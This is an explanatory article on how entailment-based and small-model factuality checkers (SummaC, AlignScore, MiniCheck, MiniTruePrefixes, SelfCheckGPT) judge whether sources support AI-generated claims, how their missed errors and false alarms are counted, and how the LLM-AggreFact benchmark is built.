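# How reliable entailment-based and small-model factuality checkers are, and what their missed errors mean for trust in verified outputs

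## What does a factuality checker check, and what is a missed error?

A factuality checker is a model that decides whether a document supports a given statement. Developers build checkers because language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries, often produce fluent sentences that their sources do not support, an error usually called hallucination. Some checkers are large general-purpose models instructed to do this task. Many others are small models trained only for this task, which need little enough computation to run on every sentence an AI system writes.

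For concreteness, take this invented passage as the source:

> The Harlow Street library reopened on 4 March after a two-year renovation. The work cost £3.1 million. The city paid most of it, and a private donor paid the rest.

Someone asks an AI system about the library and gets three sentences back:

> The Harlow Street library reopened in March. The renovation took two years and cost £3.1 million. A private donor paid most of the bill.

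The third sentence is wrong because the city paid most of the bill. A checker compares each sentence with the passage, scores it between 0 and 1, and passes anything above 0.5. The sentences score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.71, so all three pass and the answer gets its "verified" mark. Passing the third sentence is a missed error, and the user has no sign of it.

### Claims, documents and support

A factuality checker tests whether a sentence, called the *claim*, agrees with a text, called the *grounding document*. The grounding document might be an article that a model has summarised, a passage that a search engine retrieved, or a page that an answer cites. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced one of the best-known small checkers, defines the checker as a function $M(D, c)$ of a document and a claim, with value 1 for *supported* and 0 for *unsupported*. A claim with several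 documents counts as supported when at least one of them supports it on its own.

A sentence counts as supported only if every fact in it is supported. The second sentence of the library answer contains two facts, and a wrong price would make the whole sentence unsupported even though the two years are right. Godbole and Jia (2025) apply the same rule to whole answers in *Verify with Caution*, a re-evaluation of five checkers, so one unsupported sentence makes the answer unsupported.

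*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for whether a document supports a claim. A document P supports a claim if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, [claim]." The document doesn't have to state the claim if a reader can infer it. For example, a biography that gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 at the release, even though the number 25 doesn't appear in it. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be judged on its own, because it doesn't specify who "he" is or what time it refers to.

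The human labels that define a checker's errors are also a little uncertain, because some cases require judgment. Tang, Laban and Durrett describe a claim that a woman "lived with and later married" a man in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, paired with a passage that placed the couple there only after the wedding. It is a reasonable guess that they married in the village, but annotators can reasonably disagree about whether the passage supports it. When three of the paper's authors independently labelled 80 examples of this kind, their agreement beyond chance was 0.51 on one half of the set and 0.70 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

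### Support is not truth

A checker compares a claim with a document and never with the world. Suppose the grounding document is a tourist leaflet with a misprint: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1899." (The right year is 1889.) Four claims about the tower then fall into four different boxes:

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the leaflet** | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. |
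| **Unsupported by the leaflet** | Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | Paris built the tower for the 1900 Olympics. |

A perfect checker passes the top row and flags the bottom row, so it passes a false claim and flags a true one. Both verdicts are correct by the checker's own standard, which is agreement with the source. Researchers call this *faithfulness* and call agreement with the world *factuality*, so "factuality checker" is a somewhat misleading name for a tool that measures faithfulness.

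Summaries do contain claims that belong in the bottom-left box, true but unsupported by the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people annotate one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article concerned a London mayoral election without giving its year, and a model's summary correctly supplied "2016". They call this a factual hallucination. Of the summaries written by journalists, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support, presumably true background knowledge in most cases. Most of what the best model added was wrong. Only 26.9% of its summaries were faithful, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but factual. Those systems date from 2020, and a current model that adds a fact from memory is probably right more often.

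Whether a checker should flag a true addition depends on what the checker is for. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept one in a summary if it made the summary better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) treats it as unsupported, which is the rule in the standard benchmarks and seems right for a product that promises answers from a given set of documents. The top-right box is more worrying for a user, because no improvement in the checker will eliminate the cases in it. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation, which someone still has to carry out.

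### From three labels to two

Many checkers are based on an older task called natural language inference, or *entailment*, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. The premise *contradicts* the hypothesis if it rules the hypothesis out. Otherwise the pair is *neutral*. To check a claim against a grounding document, developers use the document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

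With the library passage as premise, "A private donor paid most of the bill" is a contradiction and "The library now has a café" is neutral. A checker labels both "unsupported", mainly because the user wants to know whether the source backs the sentence, and in both cases it doesn't. Tang, Laban and Durrett also had a practical reason to drop the separate contradiction class, since contradictions are rare in their benchmark. They relabelled the neutral and contradictory examples in their entailment training data as unsupported.

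The merger loses information. The café may well exist, whereas the donor sentence is false if the passage is right, and an editor would treat the two differently. Some evaluations therefore keep finer labels. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two question-answering systems, uses four verdicts: supported, partial, contradicted, and unsupported (the cited passages do not address the claim). The neutral label also covers much good writing. When Maynez and colleagues ran an entailment classifier over the journalists' own summaries, it labelled 47.2% of them neutral and 32.8% entailed.

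### Counting the errors

With two possible facts and two possible verdicts there are four outcomes. Take 100 claims, of which 80 are supported and 20 are not, and an invented checker, A:

| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported claims** | 72 (correct) | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| **Unsupported claims** | 7 (missed errors) | 13 (correct) | 20 |
| **Total** | 79 | 21 | 100 |

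The *miss rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, here 7 out of 20, or 35%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of supported claims that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Both rates have a row total as the denominator. The *false omission rate* is instead the share of passed claims that are unsupported, here 7 out of 79.

Plain accuracy for checker A is 85%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a "checker" that passes everything would score 80%. Benchmarks avoid this by using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims caught:

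$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{72}{80} + \tfrac{13}{20}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(90\% + 65\%) = 77.5\%.$$

Under balanced accuracy, a checker that passes every claim scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells a checking system, report that LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark of human-labelled claims, contains 22,832 supported claims and 6,488 unsupported ones. They tested a commercial model on one of its component datasets, a set of news summaries. The model passed 97.4% of the supported claims and caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. Its plain accuracy works out at about 91%, but its balanced accuracy is 67%.

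But balanced accuracy can also hide differences in how many errors checkers miss. Suppose checker B passes 56 of the 80 supported claims and catches 17 of the 20 unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 70% and 85%, which is 77.5%, the same as A's. Yet B misses 3 errors where A misses 7, and it raises 24 false alarms where A raises 8. A study by do Rosario and Atef, who work for a chatbot vendor, found a similar pattern in two real checkers. They gave the same 495 claims to Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference well within the noise. But Jev passed 23.2% of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1%, a statistically significant difference.

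The headline figure also depends on the averaging method. LLM-AggreFact computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and takes the plain mean, so a dataset with a few hundred claims counts as much as one with thousands. Pooling all the claims first would have raised Jev's score from 73.3% to 79.3% with the same verdicts.

Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on the job, so it helps to report the two rates separately. According to do Rosario and Atef, a false alarm leads to a retry or a hedge, while a miss delivers a hallucination marked as verified. Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. Both arguments are right.

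Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to check the claims that passed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measures its checker's catch rate against 59 hallucinations confirmed by experts. But the audit covered only questions on which the system had flagged something at least once, so the 59 exclude any errors in questions that were never flagged. Bounding the number of remaining errors required a separate expert probe of accepted claims.

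### One error, two names

In statistics, these outcomes are called true and false positives and true and false negatives, but the names depend on which class is called "positive", and papers on checkers do not agree. *MiniCheck* codes supported as 1, the positive class, so a missed hallucination is a false *positive*. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, and *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, make hallucination the positive class, so a missed hallucination is a false *negative*.

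| | If "supported" is positive | If "hallucinated" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim passed | false positive | false negative |
| Supported claim flagged | false negative | false positive |
| Share of supported claims passed | recall, true positive rate | specificity, true negative rate |
| Share of unsupported claims caught | specificity, true negative rate | recall, true positive rate |

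It is easy to get this backwards. Godbole and Jia report an average false positive rate of 30.6% for the largest of the original MiniCheck models, and a false negative rate of 23.8%. A reader used to medical tests, where "positive" means that the test found something, would take the first number for false alarms. It is in fact the miss rate: the model let through nearly a third of the unsupported claims. In the other direction, *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of legal chatbots, gives a compact checker called HHEM 2.1 a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.28. Hallucination is the positive class there, so the checker caught 98% of the hallucinations, and 72% of its flags were false alarms. (Many of those flags fell on suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which are hardly claims at all.)

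The meaning of "false positive" can change even within a single paper. The introduction to *MiniCheck* calls for checkers with a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct. That reasoning only makes sense if a false positive is a correct statement wrongly flagged, but the paper's own label coding implies the reverse.

From here on, a *missed error* is an unsupported claim that the checker passed, and a *false alarm* is a supported claim that it flagged, whatever the cited work calls them.

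### What people use checkers for, and why they want small ones

The most visible use of a checker is to score a model. Evaluators run the model on many documents, check every sentence it writes, and publish the share that fails as its hallucination rate. Another use is to choose among drafts. Maynez and colleagues took four candidate summaries of each article and kept the one with the highest entailment score, which raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system. In products, a checker typically reviews the output of retrieval-augmented generation, where a model writes its answer from passages that a search has fetched. *HalluGuard* (2025) presents a small model for this purpose that labels each claim as grounded or hallucinated. The product can then delete the hallucinated claims, send them back for rewriting, or mark the grounded ones.

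Checkers can also supply the reward when developers train a model. Researchers rewarded summarisers for entailed output as early as 2018. *Features as Rewards* (2026) pursues a related idea with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of a document. A missed error in training, unlike one in a product, rewards the model for the unsupported sentence, so the model may learn to write more like it.

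All of these uses require many checks. Tang, Laban and Durrett give the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each of which breaks down into 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five retrieved documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At 2024 prices, running their benchmark of about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with their own 770-million-parameter model. Do Rosario and Atef still find a large gap, putting the cost of checking a thousand claims at $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and just under five cents with Jev. At those rates, 205 checks would cost about $1.83 with GPT-6 Astra and one cent with Jev.

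## How does a checker reach its verdict?

Each of those checks runs a small model once on a piece of text and a claim, and the model returns only a number. The verdict also depends on how developers split up the answer and the document and how they combine the numbers.

### One claim through the pipeline

Suppose that the passage about the library is part of a 1,200-word council newsletter (also invented), and follow the wrong sentence, "A private donor paid most of the bill." A typical small checker handles it like this:

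1. Split the answer into claims, usually one per sentence.
2. Optionally, rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Here the rewrite might be "A private donor paid most of the bill for renovating the Harlow Street library."
3. Cut the document into chunks, because many small models do badly on long inputs. With chunks of up to 500 words that end where a sentence ends, the newsletter gives three.
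4. Score the claim against each chunk. Say the scores are 0.03, 0.71 and 0.02, with the library passage in the second chunk.
5. Keep the highest score, 0.71.
6. Compare it with a threshold, usually 0.5. The claim passes.

Write $m(d, c)$ for the model's score for chunk $d$ and claim $c$, and $d_{ij}$ for chunk $j$ of document $i$. Then steps 4 to 6 amount to

$$s(c) = \max_{i,j}\, m(d_{ij}, c), \qquad \text{verdict}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } s(c) > t \\ \text{unsupported} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

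Taking the maximum is a natural choice because most of a newsletter has nothing to do with the library bill, and an average over chunks would obscure the one passage that matters. But the rule requires all the evidence for a claim to be in one chunk. If the newsletter gives the cost on its first page and the length of the works on its last, "The renovation took two years and cost £3.1 million" may score low against every chunk, causing a false alarm. The rule also ignores contradictions, because a chunk that rules the claim out only contributes a low score, which a high score from one misleading chunk overrides.

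The maximum score can only rise or stay the same as the document gets longer. Suppose a checker gives a spuriously high score to 2% of the chunks it compares with an unsupported claim. It would miss 2% of such claims with one chunk and, if the errors are independent, $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, with ten. Real errors are probably correlated, since a claim that wrongly scores high against one chunk is more likely to do so against another. The miss rate for ten chunks would then be lower than 18%, but it would still rise with document length.

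Adjusting the threshold often does little to reduce missed errors, because most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes few verdicts. Older work picked a separate threshold for each test dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. Tang, Laban and Durrett instead fixed the threshold at the midpoint of the score range, because they thought a checker should work on new kinds of text without tuning. That seems like the fairer test, since a company that has just launched a chatbot rarely has a few hundred labelled answers to tune on. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* does recommend trying to tune the threshold where labels exist.

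Developers can add another step and split each sentence into atomic facts, the smallest statements it contains. The claim then passes only if every fact passes:

$$s(c) = \min_{a \in \text{facts}(c)} \; \max_{i,j}\, m(d_{ij}, a).$$

Checking each fact separately lets the checker match it to its own chunk, which should remove the false alarm about the cost and the two years. It also shows which part of a sentence failed. But when Tang, Laban and Durrett tried it, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed and their own best model became slightly less accurate. Sentences in their benchmark typically contained two to four facts, so each needed two to four checks instead of one, and the cost of running GPT-4 doubled to $212.

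Rewriting claims to stand alone did not improve any of the eight checkers either, even though GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Presumably a model can often infer who "he" is when the document is about one man. According to the paper, rewriting still matters when a system has to search for the document first. That seems right, because a search for "He was 25 years old" will not find a document about George Harrison.

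Large general-purpose models can check a claim without splitting the document into chunks or setting a score threshold. A developer puts the whole document and the claim in a prompt and asks for "yes" or "no". One prompt can also check several sentences against the same document. On summaries of interviews and council meetings, combining sentences this way cut the cost of GPT-4 from $16.70 to $6.72 with about the same accuracy. It saves little when each sentence has its own retrieved evidence.

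### Why entailment models failed on whole documents

In the first attempts, researchers gave an off-the-shelf entailment model the whole document as the premise and a summary or a summary sentence as the hypothesis, then read off the probability of "entailed". This seemed promising because such models came close to human performance on their own test sets.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested an entailment model on 503 sentences from machine-written news summaries, each paired with its full article. The model's balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above chance. An earlier attempt to pick the best of several summaries by their entailment scores had sometimes increased the number of errors.

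Much of the failure comes from a mismatch in length between the texts used in training and the texts being checked. The standard entailment datasets pair one sentence with another, so models trained on them had almost no long premises to learn from. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. A competitive entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when it was given both texts whole. When it compared the last summary sentence with each article sentence separately, the probability never exceeded 0.04. One plausible reason is that a long article shares words with almost any summary of it, and two supported sentences can keep the score high despite an unsupported one. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) found a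 similar weakness in models with stronger training, whose performance dropped once the premise passed about 400 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads).

Kryściński and colleagues kept the whole document as input and changed the training data instead. They argued that comparing single sentences was not enough, because a summary sentence may combine several parts of an article, and an article sentence may contain a "she" that only makes sense with the sentence before it. They built a large artificial dataset from sentences in news articles. They labelled the original sentences consistent, along with paraphrases made by machine-translating them into another language and back. They then created inconsistent examples by rule, swapping a name, number or pronoun, or inserting a "not". For example, they changed "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" to "Snow wasn't predicted".

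FactCC, a model trained on this data, scored 74% on the same 503 sentences. A second version also marked the words in the claim that looked wrong and the relevant passage in the article, an early example of what is now called span-level detection. But FactCC had learned to find the errors that the rules produced. When Laban and colleagues later ran it on other collections of summaries, it scored below 60% on two of them.

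### SummaC: a matrix of sentence pairs

Laban and colleagues went the other way. They kept the off-the-shelf entailment model and cut the text down to the size it had trained on. SummaC splits the article into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$, runs every pair through the model, and puts the entailment probabilities in an $M \times N$ matrix. For the example above, it looks like this:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
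|---|---|---|---|
| **Article sentence 1** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Article sentence 2** | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Article sentence 3** | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Article sentence 4** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Each column represents a summary sentence. The second article sentence supports the first summary sentence (0.98), the third supports the second (0.99), and no article sentence supports the last summary sentence.

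The simpler version of SummaC takes the maximum of each column and then the mean of the maxima:

$$\text{score} = \frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67.$$

The maximum here is the same rule as in the pipeline above. The mean gives a summary with an unsupported sentence a score of 0.67, which would pass at a threshold of 0.5. The problem grows with length. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average about 0.89. If one unsupported sentence makes an answer unsupported, as in the rule that Godbole and Jia use, a checker should take the lowest sentence score or report a verdict for each sentence. The mean makes more sense as a rough grade for a whole summary.

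The second version of SummaC uses the whole column to make its score less dependent on a single number. Entailment models make mistakes, and the maximum keeps only the highest score, even when that score is wrong. This version instead sorts the scores into bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With five bins, the first column (0.02, 0.98, 0.43, 0.00) becomes (2, 0, 1, 0, 1), because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. A learned weight for each bin turns the counts into a score, and the system averages these scores over the summary sentences as before. The real system uses 50 bins, and 10,000 of the artificial FactCC examples were enough to learn the weights.

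The binned version did better than the plain maximum on its developers' benchmark, but nobody can trace a low score back to one article sentence. It also depends on a well-chosen threshold. When Tang, Laban and Durrett replaced the tuned thresholds with a fixed one, the binned version lost 9.2 points of balanced accuracy on their benchmark, while their best model lost 0.4.

Splitting the text into sentences does not resolve the objection from Kryściński and colleagues that when a summary sentence combines two article sentences, neither entails it alone. The gain from splitting was also smaller than the results described so far suggest. With an entailment model trained on one standard dataset, the simpler version of SummaC scored 56% on whole texts and 70% on sentence pairs. When a second dataset, VitaminC, was added to the training, it scored 72% on both. Better training data could therefore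 raise the score about as much as comparing sentence pairs did, and most later progress came from data.

### AlignScore: many tasks, larger chunks

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, relies on a large amount of training data. Many language tasks besides entailment involve asking whether one text agrees with another, so their datasets can train a checker too. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe a training set of 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each pair has a label, which may be a yes or no, one of the three entailment labels, or a similarity score between 0 and 1. Training took five days on eight GPUs.

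AlignScore splits the document into chunks of roughly 350 words and the answer into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. SummaC uses the same method with smaller pieces. A 350-word chunk is short enough for the model to process but long enough to let it combine information from neighbouring sentences. For example, the chunk usually contains the sentence that explains who "she" is.

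Some of the 4.7 million pairs were bad. Question-answering datasets contain correct answers but few wrong ones, so the AlignScore recipe had another model invent wrong answers. It hid the correct answer in the passage and let the model fill the gap. Wang and colleagues found that the invented answer was often the same as the correct one, or nearly so, and the pair still carried the label "not aligned". They also found odd failures on names and numbers:

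| Claim (the source supports the original wording) | AlignScore | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 when she married Napoleon | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Archduchess Mari Louze was 18 when she married Napoleon | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are 2,000 ft | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are 2000 ft | 0.02 | 0.86 |

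A misspelt name hardly lowers the AlignScore value, but a missing comma drops it from near certainty to near zero. The same authors produced the retrained model in the last column by removing suspicious examples, keeping about a tenth of the data, and adding pairs in which a language model had altered a name or a number. Its average score was higher than AlignScore's on each of their four benchmarks, but some of the gain comes from a stronger base model.

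### MiniCheck: training on missing evidence

*MiniCheck* took the same idea further, with a training set less than a hundredth the size of AlignScore's. It argues that existing small checkers failed in two situations: when a sentence contains several facts, and when the evidence for one fact is spread over several sentences. One of its examples has both problems. A model summarised a broadcast interview by writing that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control, but that experts disagree. A checker has to notice that "experts disagree" covers both excuses, while the expert in the transcript accepts the one about weather and rejects only the one about labour.

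Entailment datasets contain few such cases, and there were only enough human-labelled errors for testing. So Tang, Laban and Durrett used two methods to generate training data with GPT-4.

The *claim-to-document* method starts from a human-written sentence and builds documents around it. One such sentence, from Wikipedia, states that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

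1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts. Here there are two: over 5,000 members of the caravan were staying at the stadium, and the stadium has a capacity of 3,000.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that support the fact only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence might state that a renovation doubled the number of seats, and the other that the stadium used to hold 1,500.
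3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all the sentences but never draws the conclusion. The number 3,000 doesn't appear anywhere, yet the article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another article with one sentence left out. Without the old figure of 1,500, a reader learns that the capacity has doubled but not what it is now. The claim is unsupported, although the new article looks much like the old one.
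5. A model recombines the facts into every possible smaller claim, and each of these goes with each article.

The fourth step can fail because the remaining text may still imply the fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the leftover sentence and the other facts in the claim together support that fact. This check removed 53% of the articles that were supposed to lack support.

The last step multiplies the data. A claim with $l$ facts has $2^l - 1$ non-empty combinations, so two facts give three claims and four facts give fifteen. The labels follow from the construction. If an article lacks a sentence needed for fact $a$, every combination that contains $a$ is unsupported and every other combination is supported. For the stadium:

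| Article | Over 5,000 members at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| Leaves out the old capacity | supported | unsupported | unsupported |
| Leaves out who is camping there and how many | unsupported | supported | unsupported |

Every claim in the table appears with both labels, so a model can't learn to recognise unsupported claims by their wording or pass a claim because the article is on the right topic. It has to check whether the article contains the particular sentence that supports the claim.

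These articles are artificial, and GPT-4 wrote them to order, so the second method starts from real ones. The *document-to-claim* method works as follows.

1. Divide a news article into three chunks, and have GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence of at most 15 words. The authors assume that a one-sentence summary of a short text is correct.
2. Split each summary into facts and recombine them, as before.
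3. Delete one sentence at a time from the chunk. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges for every fact whether the shortened chunk still supports it. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts do.
4. Pair each summary with the other two chunks of the same article and label those pairs in the same way. News articles repeat themselves, so another chunk sometimes supports the claim in different words.

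In one example, the summary puts the potential cost of film delays at $500 million. The chunk gives perhaps $400 million for three big films and $100 million or more for the smaller ones, but not the total, so it must contain both figures to support the summary.

In the first method, the label comes from how the article was built, and GPT-4 only judges short, easy pieces. In the second, GPT-4 judges the real text directly, so its misses go into the training data. Both methods produce some noisy labels. Three authors labelled 80 of these examples by hand and settled their disagreements, and the automatic labels matched theirs in 80% of the claim-to-document half and 78% of the other half. Those samples are small, but about one label in five seems to be wrong or at least debatable.

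The elaborate procedure was worthwhile. When GPT-4 was simply asked to write summaries and insert errors, a model trained on that data did worse than chance on examples from the claim-to-document method.

### The training mix and the models

Each method contributed 7,000 synthetic examples, for a total of 14,000. The researchers added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset that people wrote to be hard for existing models, choosing only examples that had fooled those models. They fine-tuned two older language models, DeBERTa (355 million parameters) and Flan-T5 (770 million), on the combined 35,000 examples. A third version, also with 355 million parameters, started from AlignScore and added only the 14,000 synthetic examples. All three models trained on the document-to-claim data last, which gave better results than mixing all the data together. The researchers suspect that ending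 on real articles keeps the model from adapting too closely to GPT-4's prose.

The synthetic examples matter more than you would expect from their number. Without them, the Flan-T5 version's balanced accuracy on the benchmark fell by almost 15 points with the threshold fixed at 0.5, and by about 6 points with thresholds tuned for each dataset. So over half of the benefit at the fixed threshold seems to have come from scores falling on the right side of 0.5, and the rest from telling supported and unsupported claims apart more reliably.

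Running the Flan-T5 version on the whole benchmark cost $0.24, based on 18 minutes on one GPU rented at $0.80 an hour. The two smaller versions took 15 minutes. Claude 3 Opus, a large model of the time, cost $165, even more than GPT-4.

A few months later, Bespoke Labs worked with two of the original authors to release a larger version with 7 billion parameters. *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* lists broadly the same training mix, with 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, again 7,000 from each method. Despite its name, the model is a fine-tuned version of InternLM2.5, which belongs to a different family. "Llama-3.1" refers to the model that replaced GPT-4 in writing the synthetic data. Bespoke Labs credits most of the improvement to careful selection of that data but hasn't disclosed its methods, so outsiders can't easily test how much is due to the data and how much to using a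 model nine times the size.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Text it reads at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million from seven tasks | about 350 words |
| MiniCheck, from AlignScore | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic | about 400 tokens |
| MiniCheck, from DeBERTa | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | about 400 tokens |
| MiniCheck, from Flan-T5 | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | 500 words |
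| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | 32,000 tokens |

The last column may matter most in practice. A window of 32,000 tokens holds a document of perhaps 20,000 words, so for most uses there is only one chunk and the maximum rule has no effect, unless the claim is checked against several documents. The model is still designed to check one sentence at a time. In the model card's example, the document is a sentence about students gathering in the school library to study for their final exams. The claim that they are preparing for an examination scores 0.984, and the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.011. A check takes about 200 milliseconds on one GPU, according to Bespoke Labs' product page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

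The MiniCheck models don't explain their verdicts or identify the words that caused them. A user who wants to know which part of a sentence failed has to split the sentence into facts and check each one.

### Checking a sentence before it is finished

Most compact checkers since then have also taken a document and a finished text as input and returned a label or a score. HalluGuard and Jev, from the previous section, work this way, as does HHEM, the model behind a well-known public ranking. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* how the company Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to track the hallucination rates of language models.

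*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces MiniTruePrefixes, a checker with 1 billion parameters that takes a document and the beginning of a text. It returns the probability that the document entails this beginning, again with a threshold of 0.5. Language models write one token at a time, and an ordinary checker can check a sentence only once it is complete, when any error has already been written.

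Entailment needs a new definition for prefixes, because half a sentence may not state anything. A document entails a prefix if it entails some sensible completion of that prefix. The library passage entails "The library reopened in", which could continue with "March". It doesn't entail "The library reopened in May", because it wouldn't entail any continuation of those words.

The training labels follow from the definition. In a summary that contains an error, every prefix that stops before the first unsupported stretch of words is entailed, and every prefix that includes all of that stretch is not. The training data leaves out prefixes that stop partway through it because their labels are unclear. The model was trained first on whole summaries and ANLI, and then on prefixes.

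A checker like this can steer the writer. At each step the language model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell_i}$. MiniTruePrefixes computes the entailment probability $p_i$ of the text with that token added. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the system lowers the score:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \lambda \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}.$$

The change multiplies the token's weight by $\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a token with $p_i = 0.1$ keeps one ninth of its weight, and one with $p_i = 0.4$ keeps two thirds. The penalty makes a bad token less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the writer may still produce a wrong name if it gave that name a much higher weight than the alternatives. A token that the checker wrongly scores above 0.5 gets no penalty.

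Harary and colleagues tried this on 2,500 BBC articles with a 3-billion-parameter model. The share of supported sentences in its summaries rose from 76.2% to 82.4%, a little above the 81.5% of an unaided 8-billion-parameter model. The main judge of support was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which was trained on ANLI, as was the checker used for steering, so the two may miss the same errors. With GPT-4.1 as a second judge, the steered model also improved but scored just below the larger one. Steering made generation up to 2.9 times slower. An older method, which completes the whole summary for every candidate token and checks the result, was about 26 times slower than steering.

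The paper also warns that when a checker misses errors, the text it helped guide may look trustworthy where it is wrong, and readers may assume the text follows its source more closely than it does.

### Entailment without a source

Entailment models also appear in a method that uses no grounding document. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) starts from the idea that a model which knows a fact will repeat it, while invented details change from one attempt to the next. The user asks the same question $N$ more times and gets sampled answers $A_1, \dots, A_N$. In the entailment variant, each sampled answer serves as the premise and a sentence $c$ of the original answer as the hypothesis, and the score is the average probability of contradiction:

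$$h(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid A_n, c).$$

A high score suggests a hallucination, so the scale runs the opposite way from MiniCheck's. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed commercial models, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among the 16 detectors in its benchmark. But it compares answers with each other, not with a source. If a model gives the same wrong opening date for the library every time, the answers agree, so the score stays low and the wrong date passes.

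## How accurate are checkers on human-labelled tests?

The best checkers score just under 80% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark, where guessing would score 50%. The implications for missed errors depend on where the human labels come from and how the benchmark averages its scores.

### What the benchmark contains

Tang, Laban and Durrett built LLM-AggreFact to test the MiniCheck models. They pooled ten existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. The annotators and their instructions vary between datasets. For example, linguists labelled the summaries of interviews and council meetings, while the labels for the news summaries come from nine earlier collections.

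Language models wrote the claims in all but one of the datasets, and the models made the errors on their own. *MiniCheck* leaves out HaluEval and SummEdits, two popular test sets, because their creators had told a model to insert errors, and such errors look unnatural. It also leaves out FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because the annotators might have consulted different articles from the one a checker receives. A claim could then be labelled "supported" even though the checker's document doesn't support it.

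Several of the datasets have a label for partial support, which the benchmark counts as unsupported. The unsupported class therefore includes both outright inventions and sentences with one debatable detail.

Because each dataset counts equally in the final score, a few claims can affect that score a lot. In AggreFact-CNN, only 57 of the 558 claims are unsupported, so a checker's verdict on one of them changes the checker's score on that dataset by almost 0.9 points.

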